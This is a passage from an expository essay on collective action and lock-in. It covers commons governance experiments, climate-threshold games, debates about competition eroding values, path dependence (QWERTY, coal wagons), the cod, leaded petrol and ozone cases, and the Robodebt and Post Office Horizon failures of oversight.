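- Those who monitor the resource are users themselves or answer to them.
- Penalties start small and rise with repeated or serious offences.
- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- The government respects the users' right to organise.
- Large systems consist of smaller ones, each with its own rules.

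In 2010 Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies of such systems and found the principles well supported. But case studies cannot easily show whether the principles cause a system to succeed, because neighbours who already trust each other may find it easier both to write good rules and to avoid overgrazing.

Laboratory experiments can separate the effect of talking from the effect of fines. In "Covenants With and Without a Sword" (1992), Ostrom, Walker and Roy Gardner had groups of eight divide tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource that paid less the more they all drew on it. Players with plenty of tokens and no chance to talk earned about 21% of the best possible gain from the resource. One discussion raised this to about 55%, and a discussion before every round raised it to 73%. Players who could fine each other but not talk fined so freely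 that they were left with 9% after costs. Groups that talked and then chose to adopt fines of their own design kept about 90%. Researchers now set AI agents similar tasks.

Talk more than doubled these players' earnings, even though they were in a prisoner's dilemma, where the reasoning about the boats implies that talk should have no effect. Many people evidently keep promises that they would profit from breaking. The 90% is harder to interpret because the groups chose whether to adopt fines, and those that did may have been more cooperative to begin with.

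### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Climate change has elements of both games. Each tonne of carbon dioxide adds a little damage, as each extra trip did in the original bay. But if a disaster such as the collapse of an ice sheet begins at a known point, each country has a strong reason to help avoid reaching it, provided the others do their part.

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, tested whether groups of six students would pay to avoid a shared loss. Each student had €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise they lost it all with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group. At 90%, each player keeps €20 if everyone pays a fair share of €20, but only €4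 on average if nobody pays. The players could not talk to each other, and only half of these groups reached the target, though several of the others came close. At 10%, none of the groups reached the target, which was reasonable because a player who pays nothing keeps €36 on average even if the group fails.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) let players announce a group target and pledge their own contributions before contributing, though neither was binding. They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, in groups of ten, and did not mention the climate. Each student had €11 to buy up to ten poker chips at 10 cents and ten at €1, plus €20 they could not spend. Each chip bought paid every player in the group 5 cents. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15.

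When the target was fixed at 150 chips, eight of the ten groups reached it, and in each of the other two a single player broke a pledge. All ten groups succeeded when the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. But every group failed when the target could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips and a spinning wheel set it afterwards.

The payoffs explain why. Within that range, each additional chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to each player, and pays each player another 5 cents. The ten players together gain €2 from a chip that costs €1, but the buyer gets back only 20 cents, so the uncertain target has turned an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

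Players also broke their pledges more often when the target was unknown. With a known target, 98% contributed at least what they had pledged. With an unknown one, 82% contributed less than they had pledged, and the average group proposed about 166 chips, pledged about 158 and contributed 77. Some players said they had proposed less than the safe figure of 200 because a lower number would seem more credible to the others.

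Very precise science might fix this. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* reports a later experiment in which Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range. With the payoffs above, a player recovers the price of an expensive chip only if the range is narrower than about 16 chips. All the groups facing ranges of 30 or 20 chips failed, while four in ten succeeded with a range of 10.

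| Experiment | Players per group | What each player could lose | Target | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milinski and colleagues | 6 | the rest of €40, with 90% probability | €120 | 5 of 10 |
| | 6 | the same, with 50% probability | €120 | 1 of 10 |
| | 6 | the same, with 10% probability | €120 | 0 of 10 |
| Barrett and Dannenberg, first experiment | 10 | €15 | 150 chips | 8 of 10 |
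| | 10 | €10 to €20 | 150 chips | 10 of 10 |
| | 10 | €15 | 100 to 200 chips | 0 of 10 |
| | 10 | €10 to €20 | 100 to 200 chips | 0 of 10 |
| Barrett and Dannenberg, later experiment | 10 | €15 | 135 to 165 chips | 0 of 10 |
| | 10 | €15 | 140 to 160 chips | 0 of 10 |
| | 10 | €15 | 145 to 155 chips | 4 of 10 |

Scientists would normally narrow the range for a climate threshold only after countries had begun to act or failed to. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) imitated this in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* with 240 people in groups of six, each with 40 Australian dollars. For five rounds the players knew only that the target lay between $0 and $240. Some groups then unexpectedly learned that it lay between $84 and $156, which made little difference. Others learned that it lay between $108 and $132, and these groups contributed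 more and lowered the risk, but not reliably.

The players in these experiments were mostly students with a few dozen euros or dollars at stake. They had equal wealth and no voters to answer to, and nobody could exclude or punish a player who contributed nothing. The results are therefore weak evidence of how much countries will cut their emissions. But they are a good reason to doubt that fear of a disaster with an uncertain trigger point will by itself make countries cooperate, because it failed to make the players cooperate under conditions that were in most ways easier.

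### Does competition remove everything else?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a much larger conclusion from problems like these. In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), he argued that unchecked competition could eventually eliminate everything people care about. He imagined a future in which minds run on computers and can be copied. Minds that ignored play, art and friendship could put all their resources into copying themselves, and so outnumber the rest. They might also replace parts of themselves with more efficient modules until no conscious being remained. He suggested that people enjoy music and humour partly because such displays helped their ancestors attract mates and allies, and that more efficient ways of proving one's quality could make these displays useless. He presented this future as a possibility, not a forecast. The only lasting protection he saw was a "singleton",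 a world order with one decision-making body at the top that could limit competition.

In *Meditations on Moloch*, named after the god of child sacrifice, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014) generalized the argument to explain why societies do what nobody wants. Whenever people compete for one thing, someone can get more of it by giving up something else of value. Those who do this prosper, and the others must copy them or disappear. In the end everyone is as competitive as before, but they have lost what they gave up. In one of his examples, a garment manufacturer wants to pay his workers more but would lose his customers to a cheaper rival if he did.

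Alexander lists four things that have slowed this down: spare resources, physical limits (an exhausted worker produces less), the need to please customers and voters, and coordination. He expects technology to weaken the first three. Robots don't tire, for instance, and a fully automated company doesn't have to attract workers. That leaves coordination, which he hopes will come from a superhuman AI that shares human values and can suppress all competition.

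His examples mix the two games. In one, the law of an imaginary country requires everyone to give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and to kill anyone who refuses or who fails to enforce the law. Everybody hates the law but obeys it. This is an assurance game, which the citizens could quickly end if each knew that the others would stop too. It doesn't force them to give up one value after another. The argument that values are steadily lost holds only if the game is a prisoner's dilemma and those who show restraint lose out permanently.

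This last requirement is stricter than it looks. Suppose two communities start equally rich, but one grows by 5% a year while the other spends more on festivals and grows by 4%. After 500 years the festive community owns less than 1% of their combined wealth, but it is far richer than when it began and still holds festivals. Falling behind destroys the festive community only if the richer one can take what it has or outbid it for something it cannot do without.

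Törbel kept its grazing rule for centuries, and farmers in Valencia have shared irrigation water under their own rules for at least as long. These cases refute the idea that competition always wins. If it did, as a literal reading of Alexander implies, someone would have broken the rules, prospered and forced the others to follow. The cases are weaker evidence about firms and countries that anyone can undercut. Ostrom's systems had between 50 and 15,000 users, each lay within one country, and her first design principle is a means of keeping outsiders out, which Alexander's garment manufacturer does not have.

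Limits on competition between strangers offer a test. Britain's Ten Hours Act of 1847 restricted the working day of women and young people in textile mills, and a mill owner, John Fielden, brought the bill before Parliament. Foreign mills could work longer hours, yet the British cotton industry remained the world's largest for decades, and working hours kept falling.

Countries have agreed to end harmful practices even with no higher authority to enforce the rules. In 1911 the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain, acting for Canada, banned hunting fur seals at sea. The countries that owned the breeding islands gave the others a share of the skins, so every country was better off staying in the treaty. The main herd grew several-fold over the following decades, although Japan left the treaty during the Second World War and the parties had to negotiate a new one in 1957.

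Barrett and Dannenberg point to MARPOL, a treaty that limits the oil that tankers release into the sea. It set a technical standard for ships. As more countries adopt the standard, tankers that don't meet it can enter fewer ports, so each country gains more by adopting it. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that stayed out. In each case, negotiators turned a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game by changing the payoffs so that joining was better than free riding, provided enough others joined.

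*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, objects to his psychology instead. It traces his pessimism to an apparent assumption that people are 100% selfish, and argues that the outlook would change if they were only 95% selfish. The laboratory evidence partly supports this. With an unknown target, wholly selfish players would have bought no chips, but Barrett and Dannenberg's groups bought 77 on average, which was still far too few to save them.

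The claim that competition removes every other value is false as a general law. It is more plausible when newcomers can enter freely, those who fall behind do not survive, and nobody can see or punish a breach. Some writers expect these conditions in a race to build more capable AI. Alexander could fairly answer that the limits on competition all date from an age of spare resources and dependence on human workers, which he expects to end. Historical cases cannot settle whether that age will end. His remedy is an authority strong enough to suppress all competition, but no rival could replace that authority if it chose a harmful course.

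## Why does leaving a harmful course get harder with time, and what has made it possible?

The ten skippers in the bay faced the same payoffs every week, but payoffs usually change as a course continues. A skipper who counts on the extra trip may borrow money for a bigger boat, and then she can no longer afford a ban she would once have voted for. This is an example of path dependence, in which earlier choices make later ones easier or harder. The outcome then depends on history as well as merit, and at worst the course becomes locked in.

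### Arthur's two technologies

The economist Brian Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, imagined people choosing one after another between two technologies that both improve as more people adopt them. In his simplest example, with n earlier adopters, technology A is worth

10 + 0.1n

to the next person, and technology B is worth

4 + 0.3n

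The first person would get 10 from A or 4 from B, so she takes A. A is then worth 10.1 to the second person and B is still worth 4, so he takes A too, and so does everyone after him. After 40 people have chosen A, it is worth 14 to the next person and B is still worth 4. If all 40 had chosen B instead, B would be worth 16 to the next person.

Nobody in the queue makes a mistake. In this version people keep the payoff they had on the day they chose, so the first 30 would have to accept less than A offers to benefit those behind them. If 100 people adopt A, they get 1,495 in total, whereas B would have given them 1,885. This is a collective action problem in which most of the people who would gain if the early adopters chose B haven't arrived yet.

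The example also shows how delay raises the cost of changing course. Suppose a government wants people to use B and pays each new adopter just enough to make up the difference, until B can compete unaided. If it starts at the outset, it pays 20 people a total of 63. If it waits until 40 people have chosen A, it pays 34 people about 172, and if it waits until 100 have, it pays 54 people about 435. A subsidy of 2 a head would achieve nothing at any stage. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, warned that once a technology has fallen far behind, small subsidies won't revive it, while large ones may drive out its rival.

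In another version of the model, chance decides the outcome. Half of the people prefer A by 2 and the other half prefer B by 2, and each technology gains 0.1 per adopter. Once one technology is more than 20 adopters ahead, even people who prefer the other choose the leader. If people arrive in random order, one technology will eventually get such a lead, but nobody can predict which.

### The keyboard dispute

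The most famous example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) describes how the inventor Christopher Sholes rearranged the letters on his typewriter to stop its metal arms from jamming. Remington began making the machine in 1873. Later designs avoided the jamming in other ways, and some had more sensible layouts. But when touch typing appeared in the late 1880s, people learned it on Remington's layout. Offices bought machines that trained typists could use, and learners chose the layout they would find in offices. Other manufacturers adopted Remington's layout because they could change their keys cheaply, while typists could not easily retrain.

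David gave three reasons for the result: typists' skills had to match their machines, each layout became cheaper to use as more people used it, and training was hard to undo. He also accepted that QWERTY was far worse than the layout August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. He wrote that in US Navy experiments, faster typing on Dvorak's keyboard had repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. They eventually found the Navy study and described its flaws in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996). The study compared 14 typists retrained on Dvorak's layout with 18 retrained on QWERTY. It measured the Dvorak group's progress from their first test to their last, but the QWERTY group's from the average of their first four tests to the average of their last four. Averaging the first four tests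 was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent on his layout, had reportedly run the experiment himself.

Sholes may also have chosen well. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) argues that his layout was close to the best possible for his machine, in which neighbouring arms jammed if they rose one after the other. It reports that typing Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, a book of 145,000 words, would cause this 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout. This explains why the layout made sense in 1873, but not why people still use it on computers, which have no arms.

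The ergonomics expert Donald Norman puts QWERTY's disadvantage at about 10%, and studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite put it at 2% to 6% at most. *Path Dependence*, a survey by the economic historian Douglas Puffert, concludes that history probably did leave typists with a slightly worse keyboard, but that retraining everyone would cost more than it would bring. By that standard, using QWERTY is not a harmful course, and the case is a poor guide to courses that are harmful.

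### When is a bad outcome a mistake?

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis conclude from such cases that a choice people regret was inefficient only if someone could have known of a better one and had a feasible way to bring it about. They think such inefficiency is rare, because anyone who sees a better outcome can usually profit from bringing it about. For example, an owner of technology B could pay early adopters the 63 it takes to attract them. With A still worth 10, the owner could then charge the rest of the first 100 adopters for the difference in value between B and A, collecting up to about 950 in total.

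This is a strong objection to Arthur's example as a description of ordinary markets, but it depends on someone owning the better alternative and foreseeing its value. Puffert replies that people seldom foresee the value of new technologies, and may be committed before anyone knows the payoffs. Ownership is also a problem for public harms, since no company could buy the ozone layer and charge people for the skin cancers they avoid.

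British coal wagons are a better case than the keyboard because the waste was large. Well into the twentieth century, British railways carried coal in small, old-fashioned wagons, many owned by the mines. The economic historian Peter Scott, whose work Puffert summarises, estimated that larger, modern wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56%. But the railways would have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone, and the law made them either carry the mines' wagons or pay compensation. The small wagons disappeared only after the state nationalised the railways and the mines in the late 1940s. Another historian, Va Nee Van Vleck, defended the wagons as a cheap way to make small deliveries, but Scott found that few customers needed small deliveries.

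Liebowitz and Margolis could answer that changing the law might have cost more than the waste from the wagons. Nobody has measured that cost, so neither side knows. The example still shows that the cost of leaving can depend heavily on rules that a government can change.

### Pensions and power stations

In "Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics" (2000), the political scientist Paul Pierson argued that lock-in is more likely in politics than in markets. A firm that makes bad products loses customers to competitors, but people living under a bad law have no competing law to switch to. Politicians rarely stay in office long enough to benefit from reforms that take a long time to work. People also make institutions hard to change so that their opponents cannot undo them, for instance by requiring a two-thirds majority.

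State pension schemes get harder to replace as they age. In many countries, today's workers pay for today's pensioners. If a country switches to a scheme in which people save for themselves, one generation must pay twice, once for its parents and once for itself. The longer a scheme has run, the more pensioners it has promised to pay. Pierson compared Britain, where Margaret Thatcher's government sharply cut an earnings-related pension less than ten years old, with the United States, where Ronald Reagan could do little to a system that dated from 1935. Age may not explain the whole contrast, because a British prime minister with a majority also faces fewer obstacles than an American president.

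Gregory Unruh applied the idea to energy in "Understanding Carbon Lock-in" (2000). He argued that technologies and institutions grow up together and protect each other. Cars need roads and filling stations, and once these are built, more people buy cars. The government taxes fuel to build more roads, and mechanics, drivers and highway departments gain an interest in keeping the system going. A better engine therefore has to compete with the whole system.

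Researchers estimate part of this lock-in by adding up what existing equipment will emit over the rest of its life. In 2022 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated that existing fossil-fuel infrastructure would emit about 660 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 850 billion including plants that companies were then planning. The scenarios that limited warming to 1.5 °C allowed about 510 billion tonnes from 2020 onwards. By late 2025 the Global Carbon Project, a network of scientists who track emissions, estimated that about 170 billion tonnes remained for an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C.

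These "committed" emissions are a projection that assumes owners will run their plants as long and as hard as in the past. Owners often have good reason to do so. Suppose electricity from a new coal plant costs 70 per unit, 40 for building the plant and 30 for running it, while electricity from a new solar plant with storage costs 45. Nobody would build the coal plant now, but the owner of an existing one has already spent the 40. She compares 30 with 45 and keeps burning coal. She is ignoring the sunk cost, as economists recommend, whereas Arkes and Blumer's students honoured theirs.

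She would close it if the cost of the solar plant fell below 30, or if a carbon tax added more than 15 to the cost of running hers. Fossil fuels became entrenched as they improved, and the same kind of improvement in alternatives can therefore help to displace them. The average cost of electricity from new solar plants fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2023, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency, after governments had subsidised early buyers. Such subsidies are roughly the policy that follows from Arthur's model for a technology that starts out worse but improves faster.

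### The Collingridge dilemma

Such subsidies would be cheapest at the beginning, when people know least about the alternatives. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described this as a general problem in regulating technology. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are clear, industries and habits have grown up around it, and change has become slow and expensive.

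Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem, so he wanted decision-makers to prefer options that would be cheap to correct if they turned out badly. This might mean building several small plants of different types instead of one enormous plant, even if the enormous one looked cheaper. Following this advice gives up some of the savings from scale and standardisation. It also works only if people act once they know a choice is causing harm, and the officials in charge of Newfoundland's cod did not act when they knew.

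### Northern cod

Cod had supported coastal communities in Newfoundland and Labrador for centuries before large foreign trawlers arrived after the Second World War. The catch of northern cod, the main stock, reached about 800,000 tonnes in 1968 and then fell steeply. In 1977 Canada took control of the waters out to 200 nautical miles. From then on, its Department of Fisheries and Oceans set a yearly quota meant to keep the catch to no more than about a fifth of the fishable stock. This was close to the remedy Hardin had proposed for his pasture, although foreign boats could still fish the small part of the stock beyond the 200-mile limit.

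The department's scientists estimated the stock partly from how much trawlers caught per hour. That figure stayed high while the stock shrank, because the remaining cod gathered in dense shoals and crews with better equipment knew where to find them. Inshore fishers, who waited for the cod to come to the coast, noticed in the early 1980s that they were catching fewer and smaller fish. They had little say over the quota, contrary to one of Ostrom's design principles, and officials tended to blame cold water for the poor catches. In 1986 the fishers' association paid for a study, which concluded that the department was overestimating the stock.

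Early in 1989 the department's scientists reached the same conclusion. They found that boats had been taking about twice the intended share, and that the quota would have to fall from 266,000 tonnes to 125,000 to meet the official target. The government set it at 235,000. Fish plants were the only large employers in many coastal towns, and a cut of more than half would have closed some plants at once.

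The fisheries minister, John Crosbie, closed the fishery in July 1992, by which time trawlers could no longer find enough cod to fill their quotas. About 30,000 people lost their work in the largest lay-off in Canadian history. Crosbie said the closure would last two years, but it lasted until 2024, when the government allowed a commercial catch of 18,000 tonnes.

Before 1989 the officials in charge did not know about the harm, although other people did. After that they knew, but they stood to lose by acting, and the towns had no other income. By 1992 closing the fishery had become politically possible, mainly because there was so little left to catch. The government then paid the fishers and plant workers several billion dollars over the following years. Supporting them through a smaller quota in 1989 would probably have cost much less.

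Some scientists have argued that unusually cold water around 1990 killed the cod or drove them away. In 1994 the biologists Jeffrey Hutchings and Ransom Myers examined temperature records and catches and concluded that fishing was enough to explain the collapse, because the stock had survived earlier cold periods. If they were wrong, a lower quota would have helped less than it now seems.

Norway and the Soviet Union faced a similar decision about the cod in the Barents Sea, which they managed together. When scientists reported in the late 1980s that this stock too was much smaller than expected, the two countries cut the quota for 1990 to well under half its 1988 level. Many Norwegian coastal fishers went into debt, but by the mid-1990s catches were above 700,000 tonnes a year. Warmer water also helped the stock recover. Still, the comparison shows that a government could respond in time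 to bad news about cod, even when coastal towns depended on the fishery.

### Leaded petrol

In 1921 researchers at General Motors discovered that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, and in 1923 filling stations began selling petrol containing it. People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In October 1924 five men died after working with the additive at a refinery in New Jersey, some of them in straitjackets. At a government conference the following year, the physician Alice Hamilton and others warned that exhaust fumes might slowly poison the public. A committee of experts then spent a few months studying garage workers and drivers and found no good grounds for a ban. It asked the government to continue the research, but the industry paid for most of it over the next forty years.

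Collingridge's dilemma fits the history of leaded petrol badly. In 1925 the fuel was new and easy to abandon, and the government had a serious warning. Engineers at General Motors also knew that mixing alcohol with petrol prevented knocking, but the company could not patent alcohol. Officials lacked proof of harm at low doses, and the companies that profited from the lead additive had no reason to look for it.

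American policy changed in the 1970s, initially because of smog. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required car makers to cut harmful exhaust drastically. The best device for this was the catalytic converter, which lead ruins. General Motors had sold its share of the lead business in 1962 and now needed unleaded petrol for its new cars. From 1974 the larger filling stations had to offer it. Health evidence then became more important. In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman reported that children with more lead in their teeth scored lower on intelligence tests, and in 1985 the Environmental Protection Agency ordered refiners to cut the lead in leaded petrol by about 90% within a year.

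The average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell from 12.8 micrograms per decilitre in the late 1970s to 2.8 around 1990. Congress banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996. Many poorer countries continued to use it, and in 2010 Innospec, the last big manufacturer of the lead additive, admitted bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia to keep buying the additive. Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, in 2021.

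People understood the harm better than they had in 1925, but the largest change was that a powerful industry that had once sold the lead additive now wanted it gone because it stood to gain. Stopping was also affordable, because refiners could get the same performance in other ways for a few cents a gallon. Each country could act alone, since removing the lead protected its own children whatever its neighbours did.

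### The ozone layer

Thomas Midgley, who found the lead additive, also developed the first chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, for use in refrigerators. They are neither flammable nor poisonous, and nobody had reason to suspect them until 1974, when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that they would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Collingridge's description fits this case, because by then CFCs were in spray cans, air conditioners and foam all over the world.

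The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but other uses of CFCs grew. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply every spring. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had established that CFCs caused the loss. The treaty required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 the parties agreed to end that use altogether and set up a fund to help poorer countries, which had more time. Most rich countries had stopped by 1996 and the rest of the world by 2010.

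Countries have since given up about 99% of the chemicals the treaty first covered. In 2022 the treaty's scientific advisory panel expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. However, scientists noticed in 2018 that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, where the authorities then acted against producers.

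The United States, the largest polluter, hardly faced the usual collective action problem. An official American estimate from the 1980s put the country's benefit from the treaty at about $3.6 trillion, mostly from deaths avoided over more than a century, and the cost at about $21 billion. Acting alone, the United States would still have gained about $1.4 trillion. These figures depend on how one values a life and the distant future, but the conclusion would hold even if they were wrong by a factor of ten. Other countries had less to gain from acting alone, so the treaty's fund and its trade restrictions on countries outside it mattered more to them.

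### Why did some succeed?

| Course | Serious warning | Decisive action | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern cod, Canada | 1986 | fishery closed, 1992 | 6 |
| Barents Sea cod | about 1988 | quota for 1990 | about 2 |
| Leaded petrol, United States | 1924–25 | 90% cut ordered, 1985 | about 60 |
| Leaded petrol, last country | 1924–25 | sales ended, 2021 | about 96 |
| CFCs | 1974 | treaty signed, 1987 | 13 |

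Cheap substitutes for CFCs partly explain the ozone treaty, but for many uses good substitutes did not exist when negotiations began. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had largely stopped looking for them around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely and customers had no reason to pay more for a replacement. In 1986 it said it could supply some in about five years if the market justified the investment. The prospect of a treaty therefore helped bring about the substitutes that made it affordable. Leaded petrol shows that having a substitute is not always enough, since alcohol was available as an alternative to lead from the start.

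Comparing chemicals covered by the same treaty is a fairer test. Methyl bromide, a gas farmers use to kill pests in the soil, also destroys ozone, and rich countries were supposed to stop most uses by 2005. American strawberry growers said they had no adequate replacement, and the United States obtained exemptions for them for another decade. The treaty and its trade rules were the same as for CFCs, and the United States had pushed hardest for action. The lack of a good substitute is therefore a plausible reason for the delay, although the growers were also organised and had supporters in Congress.

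The small number of companies making CFCs probably helped the phase-out, since governments could count and inspect them, and each company could expect a share of the market for replacements. But even fewer companies made lead additives, and for decades this made it easier for them to defend their product. Having few producers speeds up a phase-out when those producers can profit from the replacement. Trade penalties cannot be essential to a phase-out, because countries gave up leaded petrol without them. But without such penalties, the ozone treaty might not have progressed as quickly or been joined by every member of the United Nations.

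Whether people can see a harm explains less than one might expect about whether a society acts on it. Inshore fishers could see the cod disappearing, but this made little difference because they did not set the quota. Countries acted to protect the ozone layer even though no one could see it, although satellite pictures made the hole easy to imagine and most people were afraid of cancer. Lead harmed children without symptoms a parent would notice, and this probably did delay action until researchers could measure small effects.

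Affordability seems especially important in this comparison, but it was partly the result of government decisions. Governments gave DuPont's customers time to adapt and poorer countries money, but compensated Newfoundland's fishers only after the cod had gone. The four conditions also affected one another. A company has less reason to dispute the evidence of harm if it expects to profit from a replacement, and officials have less reason to avoid hearing that evidence if they can afford to stop.

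With so few cases, several explanations fit equally well, and a writer who knows the outcomes can easily pick the one they prefer. Comparing one problem across countries, or several chemicals under one treaty, removes only some of the differences between cases. The famous cases also tend to be those that ended late or not at all, because a course that ends early leaves little harm to write about. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence of safety from its manufacturer. People know what she prevented only because other countries had approved the drug, and some 10,000 babies there had severe malformations.

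## Do people stay in control when software carries out their decisions?

Frances Kelsey could keep thalidomide off the American market because it needed her approval to go on sale. When software makes the decisions, there may be no one in a post like hers, or the person who holds it may lack the time or evidence to refuse. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government demanded that people repay welfare debts they did not owe. In Britain, the Post Office prosecuted innocent people because a faulty accounting system showed money missing. Ministers and executives had the authority to intervene at any time, but Robodebt ran for more than four years, and the Post Office defended its system for about twenty.

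### How averaging produced false debts

Robodebt began in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments going back to 2010. Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led the official inquiry. Her July 2023 report, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, concluded that the scheme's method was inaccurate and did not comply with the law on calculating income.

That law ties benefits to what a person earns each fortnight. The tax office knew only the total each employer had paid that person over a longer period, often a year. *Justice for Robodebt* (Greggery, 2023), a lecture by the inquiry's former senior barrister, describes the procedure. Software compared the employer's total with the income the person had declared. If the two differed, she had to explain the difference online. If she did not reply or could not explain it, the software spread the total evenly over the fortnights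 and recalculated her benefit.

Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A casual worker earns $1,600 in each of 13 fortnights and claims nothing. In the other 13 she earns nothing and correctly receives $500. Her employer reports $20,800 for the year, which averages $800 a fortnight. At that income her benefit would have been

500 − 0.5 × (800 − 100) = 150

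so the software concludes that she received $350 too much in each of 13 fortnights and bills her for $4,550. She owes nothing. Averaging works for people with steady wages, but many people who claim benefits have irregular work.

Officials had occasionally used averaging before, usually when the recipient agreed and other evidence suggested a steady income. In 2014 the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, compared averaging with manual calculation. Just over 95% of the debts differed between the two methods, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

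### What the cabinet heard

A second department, Social Services, was responsible for welfare policy and law. In late 2014 its lawyers advised that debts based on annual averages might not be consistent with the legislation, and in January 2015 its officials repeated the warning. On 20 February Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, signed a brief stating that the scheme would need a change in the law.

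Six days later, Human Services had drafted a cabinet proposal stating that the scheme would not need a new law. Greggery says nobody clearly explained this reversal to the inquiry. The scheme was the same, but the drafters had removed references to averaging and added an assurance that the way income was assessed would not change. A cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March. The government wanted savings in the May budget. A new law would have needed votes from senators outside the governing coalition, and many earlier budget bills were still waiting to pass.

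The commission concluded that one senior official had deliberately misled the cabinet, but it could not conclude that two of his juniors had done so. Most of the ministers in the room therefore nominally controlled the scheme but may not have known about its central feature.

Under the old method, staff worked out each person's actual fortnightly income, which limited how many cases they could handle. The new scheme covered 866,857 possible overpayments. According to press reports, the number of letters rose from about 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week by late 2016, when the online system was running. Many recipients had to find payslips up to six years old or accept the average income figure.

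### Warnings and rulings

Within months, newspapers were reporting many complaints. In January 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry. A lawyer at Human Services advised that the law did not permit averaging. The department had also begun seeking an opinion from the government's outside lawyers, but the commission concluded that the department's head, Kathryn Campbell, told staff to stop. At Social Services, the lawyer who had approved the 2014 advice wrote new advice that contradicted it. The commission found that a more senior official had pressured her.

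Officials protected the scheme partly by avoiding documents that they would have had to act on. They left unwelcome legal advice in draft. The government hired the consultants PricewaterhouseCoopers to improve the scheme but never took delivery of their critical report. The departments assured the Ombudsman that the method of assessing income had not changed, and then cited his report in the scheme's defence. Escalation of commitment may have contributed, but the officials also had careers to protect and ministers who were counting on the money.

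Who was personally to blame is still disputed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since investigated the matter again. *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all*, an opinion piece in Independent Australia, says that press reports of the commission's findings all but exonerated Morrison and Campbell.

People who challenged their debts before the Administrative Appeals Tribunal could win. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* refers to numerous decisions that rejected income averaging. But first-level decisions did not bind anyone else, and the tribunal did not publish them. The department did not appeal them, which kept the question of averaging out of the higher courts.

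In early 2019 Victoria Legal Aid took the case of a former student, Ms Masterton, to the Federal Court. The department recalculated her debt at about $700 and then cut it to zero, and the two sides argued over whether there was anything left to decide. A second client, Ms Amato, had a debt that the department could not remove in this way. The government's most senior legal adviser confirmed that the method was unlawful, and the government conceded in November 2019, shortly before the hearing.

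Some published figures for Robodebt differ because they count different things. Mortgage Business, a trade publication, reports that the government raised $1.73 billion in debts against more than 400,000 people. The government collected far less, just over $750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* describes $1.76 billion as money recovered, but this is almost certainly the debts raised. Greggery puts the number of people affected at almost 400,000, whereas the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts it at more than 500,000.

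Another common figure is $1.2 billion. TRT World's *Australia to probe scheme that ripped $1.2B from welfare recipients* quotes a minister who gave it as the value of the debts raised. The 2020 court settlement was the same size, combining about $720 million in refunds, $400 million in cancelled demands and $112 million in compensation.

Robodebt was meant to save the government money, and it was harmful even by that standard. LSJ, a journal for lawyers, reports that ministers expected to collect more than $1 billion. After a further settlement in 2025, repayments and compensation came to $2.4 billion. Every false debt the department collected added to the refunds it would owe if it admitted the error, so stopping became more expensive each month.

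### The Post Office's missing money

In 1999 the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from the technology company Fujitsu, in its branches. The self-employed subpostmasters who ran most of these branches regularly compared the cash they held with the amount Horizon showed, and the Post Office made them pay for any shortfall. In 2015, a screen froze while one subpostmaster was recording a delivery of £8,000. She pressed the key again, Horizon recorded four deliveries, and £24,000 appeared to be missing.

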